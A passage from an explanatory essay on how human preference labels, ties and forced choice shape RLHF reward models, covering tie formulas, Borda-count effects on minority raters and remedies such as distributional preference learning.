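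Selecting people who agree with the developer could make the labels look more consistent than the public's views are, but that doesn't seem to have happened here. The screened contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, and a separate group who hadn't taken the screening test agreed 77% of the time. Both groups liked InstructGPT's answers about equally. However, they came from the same two companies, so the comparison can't show what people outside that labour market would have preferred.

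Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous demographic survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or over, and nearly 90% had a degree. About 96% of the text the contractors worked with was in English. Most of the prompts for the reward model came from OpenAI's customers, whose intentions the contractors had to guess.

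Chatbot Arena draws on far more people. Chiang and colleagues count 143 raters in Anthropic's dataset, with about 2,400 conversations each, and 90,000 Chatbot Arena users by January 2024, with fewer than three each. But these users volunteered, and their conversations were 77% in English and 5% in Chinese, with every other language below 2%. Chen and colleagues also found that the most active 1% of Chatbot Arena voters cast 22% of the votes they studied.

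Visitors to sites that rank models by vote get free access to the models but no reward for voting carefully. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) lists three kinds of poor vote that may result: careless votes, votes meant to push a favourite model up the ranking, and arbitrary votes on answers that are hard to tell apart. Its evidence comes from simulations that add poor votes to real data, because nobody knows how many of the real votes are careless. A tie button may reduce arbitrary votes, but it does little to prevent the other two kinds.

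### Instructions, time and pay

A developer's instructions can reverse a label. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling InstructGPT's training data, but to do the opposite in the final evaluation of the model. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and one answer complies while the other refuses. A contractor should prefer the answer that complies under the first set of instructions and the refusal under the second. Both labels reflect OpenAI's priorities at least as much as the contractor's own.

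The instructions for the final evaluation also defined some of the ties. When two answers were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, contractors had to give the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt somebody, or mark a tie if they couldn't tell which that was. Such a tie means that the rater doesn't know which answer is more dangerous, not that the answers are equally good.

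Anthropic mostly let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though it told them that lying isn't helpful. Bai and colleagues didn't expect the raters to check many facts, and the raters often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. A rater who had tried the links might well have chosen the other answer.

Many data workers say they have too little time for checking. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of the many who get an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for.

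Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Low pay and unpaid waiting make it hard for most workers to spend extra time on a close comparison.

Working conditions differ between projects. In OpenAI's own survey, 17 of the 19 contractors agreed that their pay was fair. Anthropic's workers reported that some of its models took longer to reply, which slowed each task, and the company raised their pay. The union surveyed workers in many kinds of data work about their conditions but didn't test the quality of their labels, so its results can't show how many comparisons time pressure makes unreliable.

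Time pressure probably makes forced choice worse. Raters without time to read two long answers properly have to guess from something visible at a glance, such as length or layout, and many of them may use the same cue. A tie option would let them say they can't tell which answer is better, but it would also give them a quick way to finish the task. To interpret many ties from one rater, a developer needs to know how much time that rater had.

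### Human labels beside AI raters and automatic checks

Developers have replaced some human labels with AI judgements. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used an AI model's judgements for harmlessness. By 2026, human comparisons are one of several sources of training signal. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) still call RLHF the standard way to align language models, but they took the preference labels for their own experiments from GPT-4.1 and used a survey of people as a check.

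*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main alternatives. For mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer against a known solution or run the code. For other tasks, an AI judge can score the answer overall or against a list of criteria.

Their own method uses no human preference labels. An AI model writes a list of criteria for each prompt. Another model decides whether an answer meets each one, giving 1 point for "yes", half a point for "part" and none for "no". It also gives the answer an overall mark out of ten, while a program checks exact requirements such as a word limit. The method combines the results into one score. Two answers can get the same score, so the method doesn't have to prefer one of them.

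Other AI raters do face a forced choice, because developers copy the format of the human task. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt for an AI judge to output 1 or 2, depending on which of two Reddit answers readers would be more likely to upvote. Adding a third option might not be enough, because the language models in the kidney experiments rarely chose to flip a coin.

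AI raters can also supply labels in quantities that would be expensive to collect from people. PersonalLLM, one of the datasets that Halpern and colleagues used, has 263,256 comparisons, each with votes from ten reward models in place of human raters. The datasets they used with human raters had between 3,217 and 21,000 comparisons.

Automatic checks work best when one answer is right and the other is wrong, and forced choice also causes the least trouble in those cases. Developers who still pay for human comparisons therefore probably need them for advice, writing and questions about values, where raters have more reason to want a tie.

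## Training a reward model when some answers are tied

Developers who collect ties can drop them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, count them as half-votes, or use a formula that gives ties their own probability. These choices lead to different scores from the same raters. If raters can't mark ties, the scores depend on how undecided raters pick a winner.

### Two formulas for ties

In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to cover ties. In their version,

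P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θe^(r_B))

Swapping A and B in the formula gives the probability that B wins, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. The number θ controls how readily raters call a tie. At θ = 1 they never do, and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. If two answers have equal scores, raters call a tie a third of the time when θ is 2, half the time when it is 3, and two-thirds of the time when it is 5.

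Rao and Kupper treated a tie as a limit of perception, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. The rater perceives the gap between two scores with some noise, and calls a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold, ln θ. This solves the problem of the coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. If each grain changes the score by 0.01 and θ is 20, a drinker will call neighbouring cups a tie about 90% of the time, but will almost always prefer either the first cup or the last when comparing those two.

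Davidson proposed a different formula in 1970:

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + νe^((r_A + r_B)/2))

The probability of a tie is the last term in the denominator divided by the whole denominator, and ν plays the same role as θ. The kidney study's Min-δ model is the same formula with the scores on a different scale.

In Davidson's model, the ratio of A's wins to B's wins depends only on the gap between their scores, so a developer can drop the ties and still recover the right gap. In Rao and Kupper's model, dropping the ties exaggerates the gap.

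### One set of raters, four score gaps

If Rao and Kupper's formula describes the raters exactly, with θ at 2 and a true gap of 1 in A's favour, A wins 57.6% of the comparisons, B wins 15.5%, and 26.9% are ties. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these answers gives an estimated gap equal to the logarithm of the ratio of A's votes to B's.

| What happens to the ties | A's share | B's share | Fitted gap |
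|---|---|---|---|
| The developer drops them | 78.8% | 21.2% | 1.31 |
| Tied raters pick at random | 71.0% | 29.0% | 0.90 |
| Every tied rater picks A | 84.5% | 15.5% | 1.69 |
| Every tied rater picks B | 57.6% | 42.4% | 0.31 |

None of these methods recovers the true gap of 1. (Davidson's formula would fit the same three percentages perfectly with a gap of 1.31, so one pair of answers can't show which formula is right. That takes several pairs with different gaps.)

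As the last two rows show, if all the tied raters pick the same option, that option gains exactly ln θ (0.69 here), whatever the true gap is.

Suppose A and B are equally good. Each wins a third of the comparisons, and the other third are ties. If the raters who see a tie pick at random, the votes split evenly and the fitted gap is 0, as it should be. If they all pick A for some trivial reason, A gets two-thirds of the votes and the fitted gap is 0.69.

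Training on that score can greatly magnify the error. With β at 10, the illustrative value used earlier, a language model that originally produced A and B equally often would end up producing A about 1,000 times as often as B. In the kidney pilot, roughly 71% of coin-flippers leaned towards the majority patient. Even if only 71% of the tied raters picked A, the gap would be 0.28 and the model would produce A about 17 times as often as B.

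### When the tie-breaker marks a group

When raters break ties at random, the measured gap between two options shrinks, but the worse option doesn't come out ahead. It can come out ahead if many raters break ties using the same feature, and if that feature is associated with a group of people, the error becomes a bias against that group.

If raters who see no real difference between two kidney patients always pick the younger one, the reward model will learn to add 0.69 to the younger patient's score. An older patient whose true score is 0.5 higher will then score 0.19 lower.

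Raters might break ties between AI answers by choosing against an unfamiliar dialect, which would train the model to avoid the way some people write. If raters instead always picked the first option and the order was random, no group would be disadvantaged.

A developer who has only the forced answers can't detect this bias, because the labels would look the same if raters really preferred younger patients.

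Allowing ties removes the need for a tie-breaker, but dropping the ties can reduce a cautious group's influence, as with the two towns with equally strong but opposite views. Fitting Davidson's formula to each town separately would solve this, because the estimated gaps would be 1 and −1, which average to zero.

### Correcting forced answers afterwards

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculated the error for raters who follow Rao and Kupper's formula and break ties at random. If the true gap is g, a Bradley–Terry model finds

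fitted gap = g + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−g)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−g))]

When θ is 2 and g is 1, this gives the 0.90 in the table. The added term always pulls the gap towards zero, by at most ln((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.22 when θ is 2 and 0.96 when θ is 5. When θ is 5, a true gap of 1 appears as 0.58.

On this analysis, forced choice makes preferences look weaker but keeps them in the right order. The analysis assumes that undecided raters pick at random. McElfresh and colleagues tested this assumption in the kidney pilot and rejected it, which makes the result less reassuring.

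Each fitted gap corresponds to exactly one true gap, so a developer who knew θ could train a Bradley–Terry model as usual and then convert its gaps, turning 0.90 back into 1. Liu, Ge and Zhu instead use the converted gap during training. As printed, their procedure appears to increase the error, because training adjusts the converted gap until it matches the raters' answers. The converted gap ends at 0.90 and the model's own gap at about 0.80, further from the true gap of 1.

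The researchers tested the procedure with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score depends on how much more likely the model has become to produce it since training began. The correction raised a very small model's accuracy at identifying the preferred answer from 53% to 60%. Excluding ties, a larger model trained with the correction beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 54% or 56% of comparisons, depending on which AI model judged them. If the researchers ran the procedure as printed, something other than removing the error must explain these gains.

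Liu, Ge and Zhu had no data with ties from human raters for the paper's other main experiment, so they asked two AI models to look for ties in Anthropic's dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons. One found 847 and the other found 3,553. The researchers then trained models on mixtures of tied and untied pairs, using either ordinary DPO or a version with Rao and Kupper's formula.

The tie-aware version did better as the share of ties rose, and it clearly beat DPO when every pair was a tie. But in that case DPO was learning only from winners picked arbitrarily, so a method could have beaten it just by ignoring them. The researchers acknowledge that evidence from people would be more convincing.

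### What a model learns when developers drop ties

Chen and colleagues studied the more common practice of keeping only the comparisons with a clear winner. They note that Meta did this for its Llama 3 models, discarding pairs of similar responses before DPO.

For their translation experiments, they had a model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the translations with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They also tested summaries of Reddit posts, using a model trained with DPO to find the pairs closest in quality.

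When the researchers added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, labelling the slightly better text as the winner, the translations and summaries got worse. That supports the usual practice of dropping ties. But when they labelled the same pairs as ties and used Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's formula, the models did about as well as with clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the original model.

The next table shows how well three of the Chinese-to-English translation models distinguished new clear pairs from new tied pairs. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation of the score gap on tied pairs, both of which should be close to zero.

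| Training method | Clear pairs identified | Tied pairs identified | Gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, ties labelled as wins | 72.0% | 62.1% | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper version, ties labelled as ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

The first row shows a drawback of dropping ties. The average gap on tied pairs was small, but individual gaps were often very large. For most tied pairs, the model gave one translation a probability of winning close to either 0 or 1. Dropping ties therefore didn't make the model neutral about similar translations, because it was never trained to treat them as similar.

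The ties in this experiment were pairs of answers with close automatic scores, so the results can't show how well the formulas handle people who are undecided for other reasons. *TODO* (2024) introduced another version of DPO that accounts for ties, which also outperformed the original.

### Ties from human raters

Researchers working on AI-generated video have since trained reward models on ties marked by people. For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of videos. The annotators judged visual quality, motion and how well the video matched the prompt separately, choosing one video or marking a tie each time.

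The researchers trained one reward model with Bradley–Terry and another with Rao and Kupper's formula, setting θ at 5. They then measured how often each model correctly predicted a win for the first video, a win for the second or a tie.

| What annotators judged | Bradley–Terry | Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 52.3% | 60.5% |
| Motion | 59.4% | 64.6% |
| Match to the prompt | 53.1% | 53.6% |

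The improvement came from recognising ties. On pairs with a winner, the Rao–Kupper model was about a point less accurate for visual quality and motion, but half a point more accurate for the match to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model gave many tied pairs large score gaps, as DPO had done with the similar translations.

Its 59.4% accuracy for motion is only slightly above the 59.1% that random scores got. The test uses the cut-off for ties that gives the highest accuracy, and about 59% of the pairs were probably ties, so calling every pair a tie would be almost as accurate.

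This is better evidence than AI-labelled ties, but it comes from one kind of task. Three annotators judged each pair and a reviewer settled disagreements, so the final labels also don't show some of the annotators' uncertainty. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes a newer video reward model that uses the same formula, again with θ set to 5. This setting implies that people call two equally good videos a tie two-thirds of the time.

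### What draws mean in chatbot rankings

Chatbot rankings provide many more ties judged by people. Sites such as Chatbot Arena combine visitors' votes into a rating for each chatbot, and a tie usually moves the two chatbots' ratings closer together, as a draw does in chess.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether a draw means that two chatbots are equally good. They went through 160,000 votes from three Arena datasets in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far. Draws made up 30–40% of the votes. They ran each of four rating systems twice, once updating the ratings after every vote and once skipping the updates for draws.

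Ignoring the draws made the predictions slightly more accurate, even though the rating systems still had to predict draws. The average improvement ranged from 0.5% for one rating system to 3% for another. For example, the Bradley–Terry system's accuracy on votes about search assistants rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Discarding the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so having fewer votes doesn't explain the gain.

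Draws seemed to depend more on the questions visitors asked than on how close the chatbots' ratings were. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but they were hardly more common between chatbots with similar ratings than between those with very different ones. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong chatbot and a weak one will probably both say Paris, and we learn little from that draw about which would write a better essay.

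Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a much stronger link between ties and how closely matched the chatbots were. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall, but 21.1% for closely matched pairs, where neither chatbot won more than 60% of the decisive votes.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts as a tie. The 30–40% in Tang and colleagues' data is close to the combined share of "tie" and "both are bad" votes in the Arena data described earlier, while Lee's lower rates may exclude "both are bad" votes. Lee's pairs also included more obvious mismatches. In the median pair, the better chatbot won about 82% of the decisive votes, so there was more room for close ratings to affect how often draws occurred. Both studies could be right if close ratings make draws more common across chatbots of very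 unequal quality but do little to predict whether a particular vote between two good ones will be a draw.

How analysts treat ties also affects how many votes they need. For one of the closest pairs in Lee's data, at the tenth percentile, the better chatbot was 13.3 points above an even split when ties were dropped. Counting ties as half-votes reduced this to 10.5 points and raised the number of votes needed to detect the difference reliably from 186 to 300.

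A single threshold θ doesn't describe these votes well. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted both tie formulas to 1.37 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots. When all pairs shared one threshold, the errors in the predicted ties exceeded 10%. When each pair had its own threshold, built from a contribution by each chatbot, the errors fell about a hundredfold. Some pairs evidently tied more or less often than their score gap alone would predict.

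These differences matter more for a reward model than for a leaderboard, because reward model training uses the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Ameli and colleagues found that the top chatbots kept similar ranks across formulas. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings performed poorly when many comparisons were ties, but in a simulation on text generation, the ranking still correlated at 0.8 with the original when half the results were ties.

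### Ties that don't mean close

In the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, ties become more likely as scores get closer, so training on a pair labelled as a tie usually pulls its scores together. That makes sense when the rater finds the two answers equally good, but it can be wrong when the rater is undecided for another reason.

Two bad answers can differ a lot in how bad they are. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark individual videos as pass or fail, then built comparisons from those marks. They treated two passing videos as a tie, which discourages the reward model from scoring one much higher because of a superficial feature. But they didn't treat two failing videos as a tie, because one might have a slightly odd hand and the other a completely deformed body. A developer could likewise choose not to treat "both are bad" votes from Chatbot Arena as ties.

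Raters may also not know enough to answer. In *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties*, Seymour and Hernandez (2024) allowed for this in the design of their survey. They worked with police and a charity to map the risk of honour-based abuse, such as forced marriage, in two English counties. In South Yorkshire, 18 people with relevant experience compared pairs of local areas, drawn only from the boroughs they said they knew. They could say that the risk was about equal or skip the pair. Of their 877 comparisons, 122 were ties.

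Seymour and Hernandez fitted Rao and Kupper's formula to these answers. The ties are more plausible evidence of similar risk than an ordinary "can't decide" would be, because people who didn't know could skip. The researchers had added the tie option partly because people in earlier studies found it tiring to keep choosing between areas that both had little abuse.

Incomparable options are harder to handle. A small pay rise may not settle a choice between law and music, but it would settle a choice between two nearly identical law jobs. Rao and Kupper's formula can represent the first case with a high threshold θ and the second with a low one, but it can't represent both with the same θ. Thresholds that vary by pair, like those of Ameli and colleagues, could represent both, but estimating them takes many votes on each option, and most AI answers get only a few.

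A rater who answers "flip a coin" because two patients deserve an equal chance wants the model to choose each patient equally often. Recording a tie can give the patients equal scores, but that doesn't make a trained model choose evenly. In the idealised solution for RLHF and DPO, the model keeps its original odds between two answers with equal scores. If it favoured the younger patient nine times in ten before training, it will still do so after training on a perfectly recorded tie.

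## A college-admissions assistant: raters who care little outvote raters who care a lot

Recording ties perfectly still doesn't show how much the other raters cared about their choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary company whose AI assistant helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers are more helpful, including whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from better-off families and would rather read something else, so RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while low-income students lose advice they rely on to work out how to afford college.

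The students' incomes explain their answers, but the reward model receives only the question and the two replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context. It also includes a rater's passing mood or different reading of the instructions.

### How votes become scores

Their main theorem describes what a reward model's scores measure when hidden context affects the answers. It assumes that raters compare every pair of options equally often, that there are enough votes to make random variation negligible, and that the model can assign any score to each option.

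An option's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the other options. The name comes from a voting rule in which each candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. According to the theorem, fitting a Bradley–Terry model always ranks options by their Borda counts. The proof has four steps:

1. Fitting adjusts the scores until no small change would make the labels more probable.
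2. At that point, each option's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, equal its actual wins.
3. An option with a lower score always has fewer predicted wins than one with a higher score.
4. So the option with more actual wins must have the higher score.

With two options, an option's Borda count is its vote share, so the majority's choice scores higher. With three or more, the Borda ranking can differ from both the majority's view and the ranking by average benefit, as in this example from the paper's appendix.

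| Option | Value to raters | Average value | Share of votes won | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 60% |
| Y | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 40% against X, 90% against Z | 65% |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2 | 40% against X, 10% against Y | 25% |

(The paper's own Borda counts differ slightly because they include a half-win for each option against itself. The order is the same.)

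X has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each rival. Y still gets the highest Borda count because so many raters prefer it to Z. The count depends only on where each rater ranks an option, so it would stay the same if X were worth 1,000 to its supporters instead of 10.

Ranking by Borda count matches ranking by average benefit in some cases, such as when each rater's view of an option is its average value plus random noise with the same distribution for every option. Disagreement about the Pell Grant doesn't meet this condition, because income affects how students value grant information much more than how they value essay advice.

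A better algorithm can't recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Suppose half the raters prefer an answer about the grant and half prefer a different answer. If the grant answer is worth 3 points more to its supporters and 1 point less to everyone else, it brings an average benefit of 1 point. If the 3 and the 1 are swapped, it causes an average loss of 1 point. The raters split evenly either way, however many of them vote. Ghafouri and colleagues make the related argument that when groups disagree, pooled comparisons aren't enough to determine both how large each group is and what it wants.

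### What forced choice adds

The theorem doesn't depend on forced choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues' model already gives each option half a vote when a rater values both equally. A better-off student who very slightly prefers an answer about essays still casts a full vote for it, which counts as much as the vote of a student who can't afford college without the grant. Forced choice makes this worse if it removes a rating that people with slight preferences would otherwise have used.

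Take 100 raters. Sixty lean slightly towards answer A, which leaves out the grant, and forty need answer B, which includes it.

| How the answers count | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 60 | 40 |
| The sixty answer "tie", and each tie is half a vote for each answer | 30 | 70 |
| Each slight preference counts 1 point and each need counts 10 | 60 | 400 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, A scores 0.4 higher than B with the forced votes, while B scores 0.8 higher than A with the half-votes. With β at 10, the illustrative value used earlier, a language model that was equally likely to produce A or B before training would produce A about 58 times as often as B after training on the forced votes. After training on the half-votes, it would produce B about 4,800 times as often as A.

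The tie option helps here because it crudely measures how strongly raters prefer an answer. B wins if more than 20 of the 60 raters who lean towards A answer "tie". But the option can also overcorrect. If 90 raters prefer A by one point each and 10 prefer B by five, A brings more total benefit, 90 points to 50, yet B would win by 55 votes to 45 if all 90 answered "tie". And if the majority had a moderate preference instead of a slight one, few of them would answer "tie", and the people who need B would lose as before.

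How much forced choice matters also depends on how consistently people act on slight preferences. In the Bradley–Terry model, people act on them erratically, so a small difference in value produces a nearly even split. The 60 raters who slightly prefer A would then divide almost equally, and B would win even under forced choice. If all 40 of the others choose B, A needs more than 50 of the 60 (83%) to win.

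The earlier experiments fall on both sides of that line. If the 60 chose A as often as the kidney pilot's coin-flippers leaned towards the majority patient (about 71%), A would get 43 votes. At the rate implied by Bigman and Gray's question about saving women or men (87% to 90%), A would get between 52 and 54. A developer can't tell from forced answers alone which case applies.

### Too few low-income raters

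The Pell Grant story also has a recruitment problem, because the company's customers are mostly well off. Li, Fang and colleagues note in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* that labeller populations are often uneven because some groups have less access or take part less. Suppose 40% of the students who will use the assistant need answer B, but only 20% of the raters do. The table shows B's share of the vote if everyone else leans slightly towards A.

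| Raters who need B | Forced choice | Slight preferences recorded as ties |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as recruited | 20% | 60% |
| 40%, as in the population | 40% | 70% |

Better recruitment doubles B's share under forced choice, but A still wins. Better recruitment alone would change the result only if more than half the population needed B. Adding a tie option changes the result even with the skewed sample, if enough people with slight preferences use it.

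Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on preference learning, recommends stratified sampling, which guarantees a minimum number of answers from each group. The chapter also explains how recruitment and pooling can reinforce each other. A model learns little about a group with few raters and serves it badly, so people in that group use the system less and supply even less data.

### Does RLHF at least respect majorities?

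RLHF may treat majorities better than the example with X, Y and Z suggests. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, point out that developers usually have only one person judge each pair. Each answer then wins either all or none of the votes against a given rival, so its Borda count depends only on how many rivals it beats. An answer that beats every rival therefore always gets the highest score. For pairs judged by several people, Xiao and colleagues propose training only on the majority's choice, which has the same effect and would put X first.

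This is an improvement for majorities, but the guarantee is weaker when only one person judges each pair, because that person then counts as the majority. If the company asks one randomly chosen rater out of the 100 to compare A with B, the label favours B 40% of the time, and the guarantee applies to whichever answer that rater picked.

The proposal to use several raters follows the majority, but it doesn't help the 40 who need B. It turns a 60–40 split into a win for A, however little the 60 care. Xiao and colleagues also assume strict preferences and say ties can be "resolved arbitrarily". If the 60 answered "tie", that arbitrary decision would determine the winner. Resolving every tie in A's favour would produce the same 60–40 result as forced choice.

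Xiao and colleagues accept the complaint about minorities. In their example, three voters prefer one answer and two prefer another, and they write that a model producing only the first answer ignores the other two voters. They suggest that the model produce the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. For larger sets of answers, they propose dividing raters into groups with compatible views and weighting each group's preferred mix of answers by the group's share of raters. They prove that RLHF's reward modelling doesn't generally achieve this.

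### Reasons to exaggerate

A rater who can't report how much an answer matters may have a reason to report something false instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known for this problem.

Suppose three raters rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, and two rank them Y, X, Z. If everyone is honest, X wins 8 comparisons, Y wins 7 and Z wins none. If the two who like Y best claim to prefer Z to X, even though all five raters consider Z the worst answer, X falls to 6, Z rises to 2, and Y wins with 7.

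Tie options have a similar weakness. Someone who slightly prefers A is more likely to get it by voting for A than by answering "tie". The 70–30 result therefore depends on raters being willing to give up some influence when they don't care much.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) look for rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting. One solution is to hold a separate vote on each decision the system will face and count only which side each person is on. Nobody can then gain influence by exaggerating, but the system also ignores honest differences in how much people care. A developer who wants to use strength of preference has to trust the raters or discourage exaggeration some other way.

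### Asking how much people care

An alternative is to ask raters how strong each preference is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that vote shares are a poor substitute for this information. Removing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice would each win nearly every vote, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

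The researchers asked five labellers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one AI answer with another, and collected over 25,000 judgements. Labellers reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than making an ordinary comparison. The researchers then compared ordinary DPO with a version that learns from the amounts.

In one experiment, labellers judged individual answers and then chose between two whole models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts labellers would pay favoured the labeller's preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for ordinary DPO. In a larger experiment, the two methods picked the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers gave more weight to answers labellers would pay more for, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The new method was worse on style differences, which suggests it gave up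 small improvements for larger ones.

More detailed questions can also produce noisier answers. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* found in 2014 that comparisons gave more accurate estimates than numerical scores when the noise in the comparisons was low enough.

Whitfill and Slocum's results concern trade-offs between prompts rather than between people, and they say they are trying to satisfy only the developer's preference. Applying their method to the admissions assistant would require comparing how strongly different students feel. Money is an awkward scale for that because the students who most need the grant can afford to pay the least.

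Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which stops a labeller who names larger sums from having more influence. This also removes real differences in how much people care overall, so a student who finds every answer mildly interesting would count as much as one whose education depends on the answers.

Economists have long disagreed about whether such comparisons between people make sense. Wojtowicz and colleagues justify adding up individual benefits with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It shows that, under certain conditions, a measure of social benefit has to be a weighted sum of individual benefits, but somebody still has to choose the weights. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, since intense preferences aren't always needs.

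If everyone's benefits do fit on a common scale from 0 to 1, we can calculate how much benefit can be lost by training on comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that a training method delivers. Suppose that raters choose an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99% of the time, and that each rater makes one comparison. By the paper's formula, for any method there is some population in which the distortion is at least 2.5, so people get on average no more than about 40% of the best achievable benefit.

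The unavoidable loss grows as raters become more consistent, because consistent answers reveal less about how strongly raters feel. For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues found that the worst case can grow exponentially when training must keep the model close to its original version. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this growth to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the original model tends to produce. If the two match, a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. Both papers describe worst cases, so neither shows how much benefit real users lose.

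### Changing how answers are combined

Other remedies keep the comparisons and change how training uses them. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, each answer has a mean score m and a standard deviation s, and

P(A chosen) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is again the cumulative bell curve. A large s suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the answer.

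The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without telling the model which goal each label was based on. They first had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data using the opposite goal, because the prompts would otherwise have revealed the goal. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the combined data, so the method detected that information was missing.

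The researchers then used the ranges to choose more cautiously. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of 187 pairs produced by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Another version of the method, which judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, reduced this to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

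This kind of caution might not help low-income students. It penalises answers that some raters strongly dislike, which is useful when the answer is dangerous. But an answer about the Pell Grant could also have a wide range, with one group ranking it first and another near the bottom. A cautious system might then prefer a bland answer that nobody minds. The range is probably more useful as a reason for the developer to find out who disagrees and why.

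Another approach is to train separate reward models for raters with different tastes. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of their choices, slightly worse than chance. Sorting the data into three clusters and training a model on each raised this to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6.

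The simulation shows that pooling incompatible tastes can produce a model that serves nobody well. It can't show that large groups outweigh small ones, because each group had 20 raters, even though the paper calls one of them the majority. The reward models were also simple logistic regressions, and the researchers didn't use them to train a language model.

Separate models suit an admissions assistant, since it can give different students different answers. It could ask whether a student needs financial help. Separate models are less useful when one decision affects everybody. A hospital with one kidney to transplant still has to choose a patient, even if it has modelled every group of raters perfectly.

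For shared decisions, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose giving each option a probability that reflects how many people rank it first. Comparisons give only an upper limit on that number. If an option gets 30% of the vote against some rival, no more than 30% of raters can rank it first. The method calculates this limit for every option and sets the probabilities in proportion to these limits. With A and B, it would produce A 60% of the time and B 40%, whereas RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the original model would always produce A.

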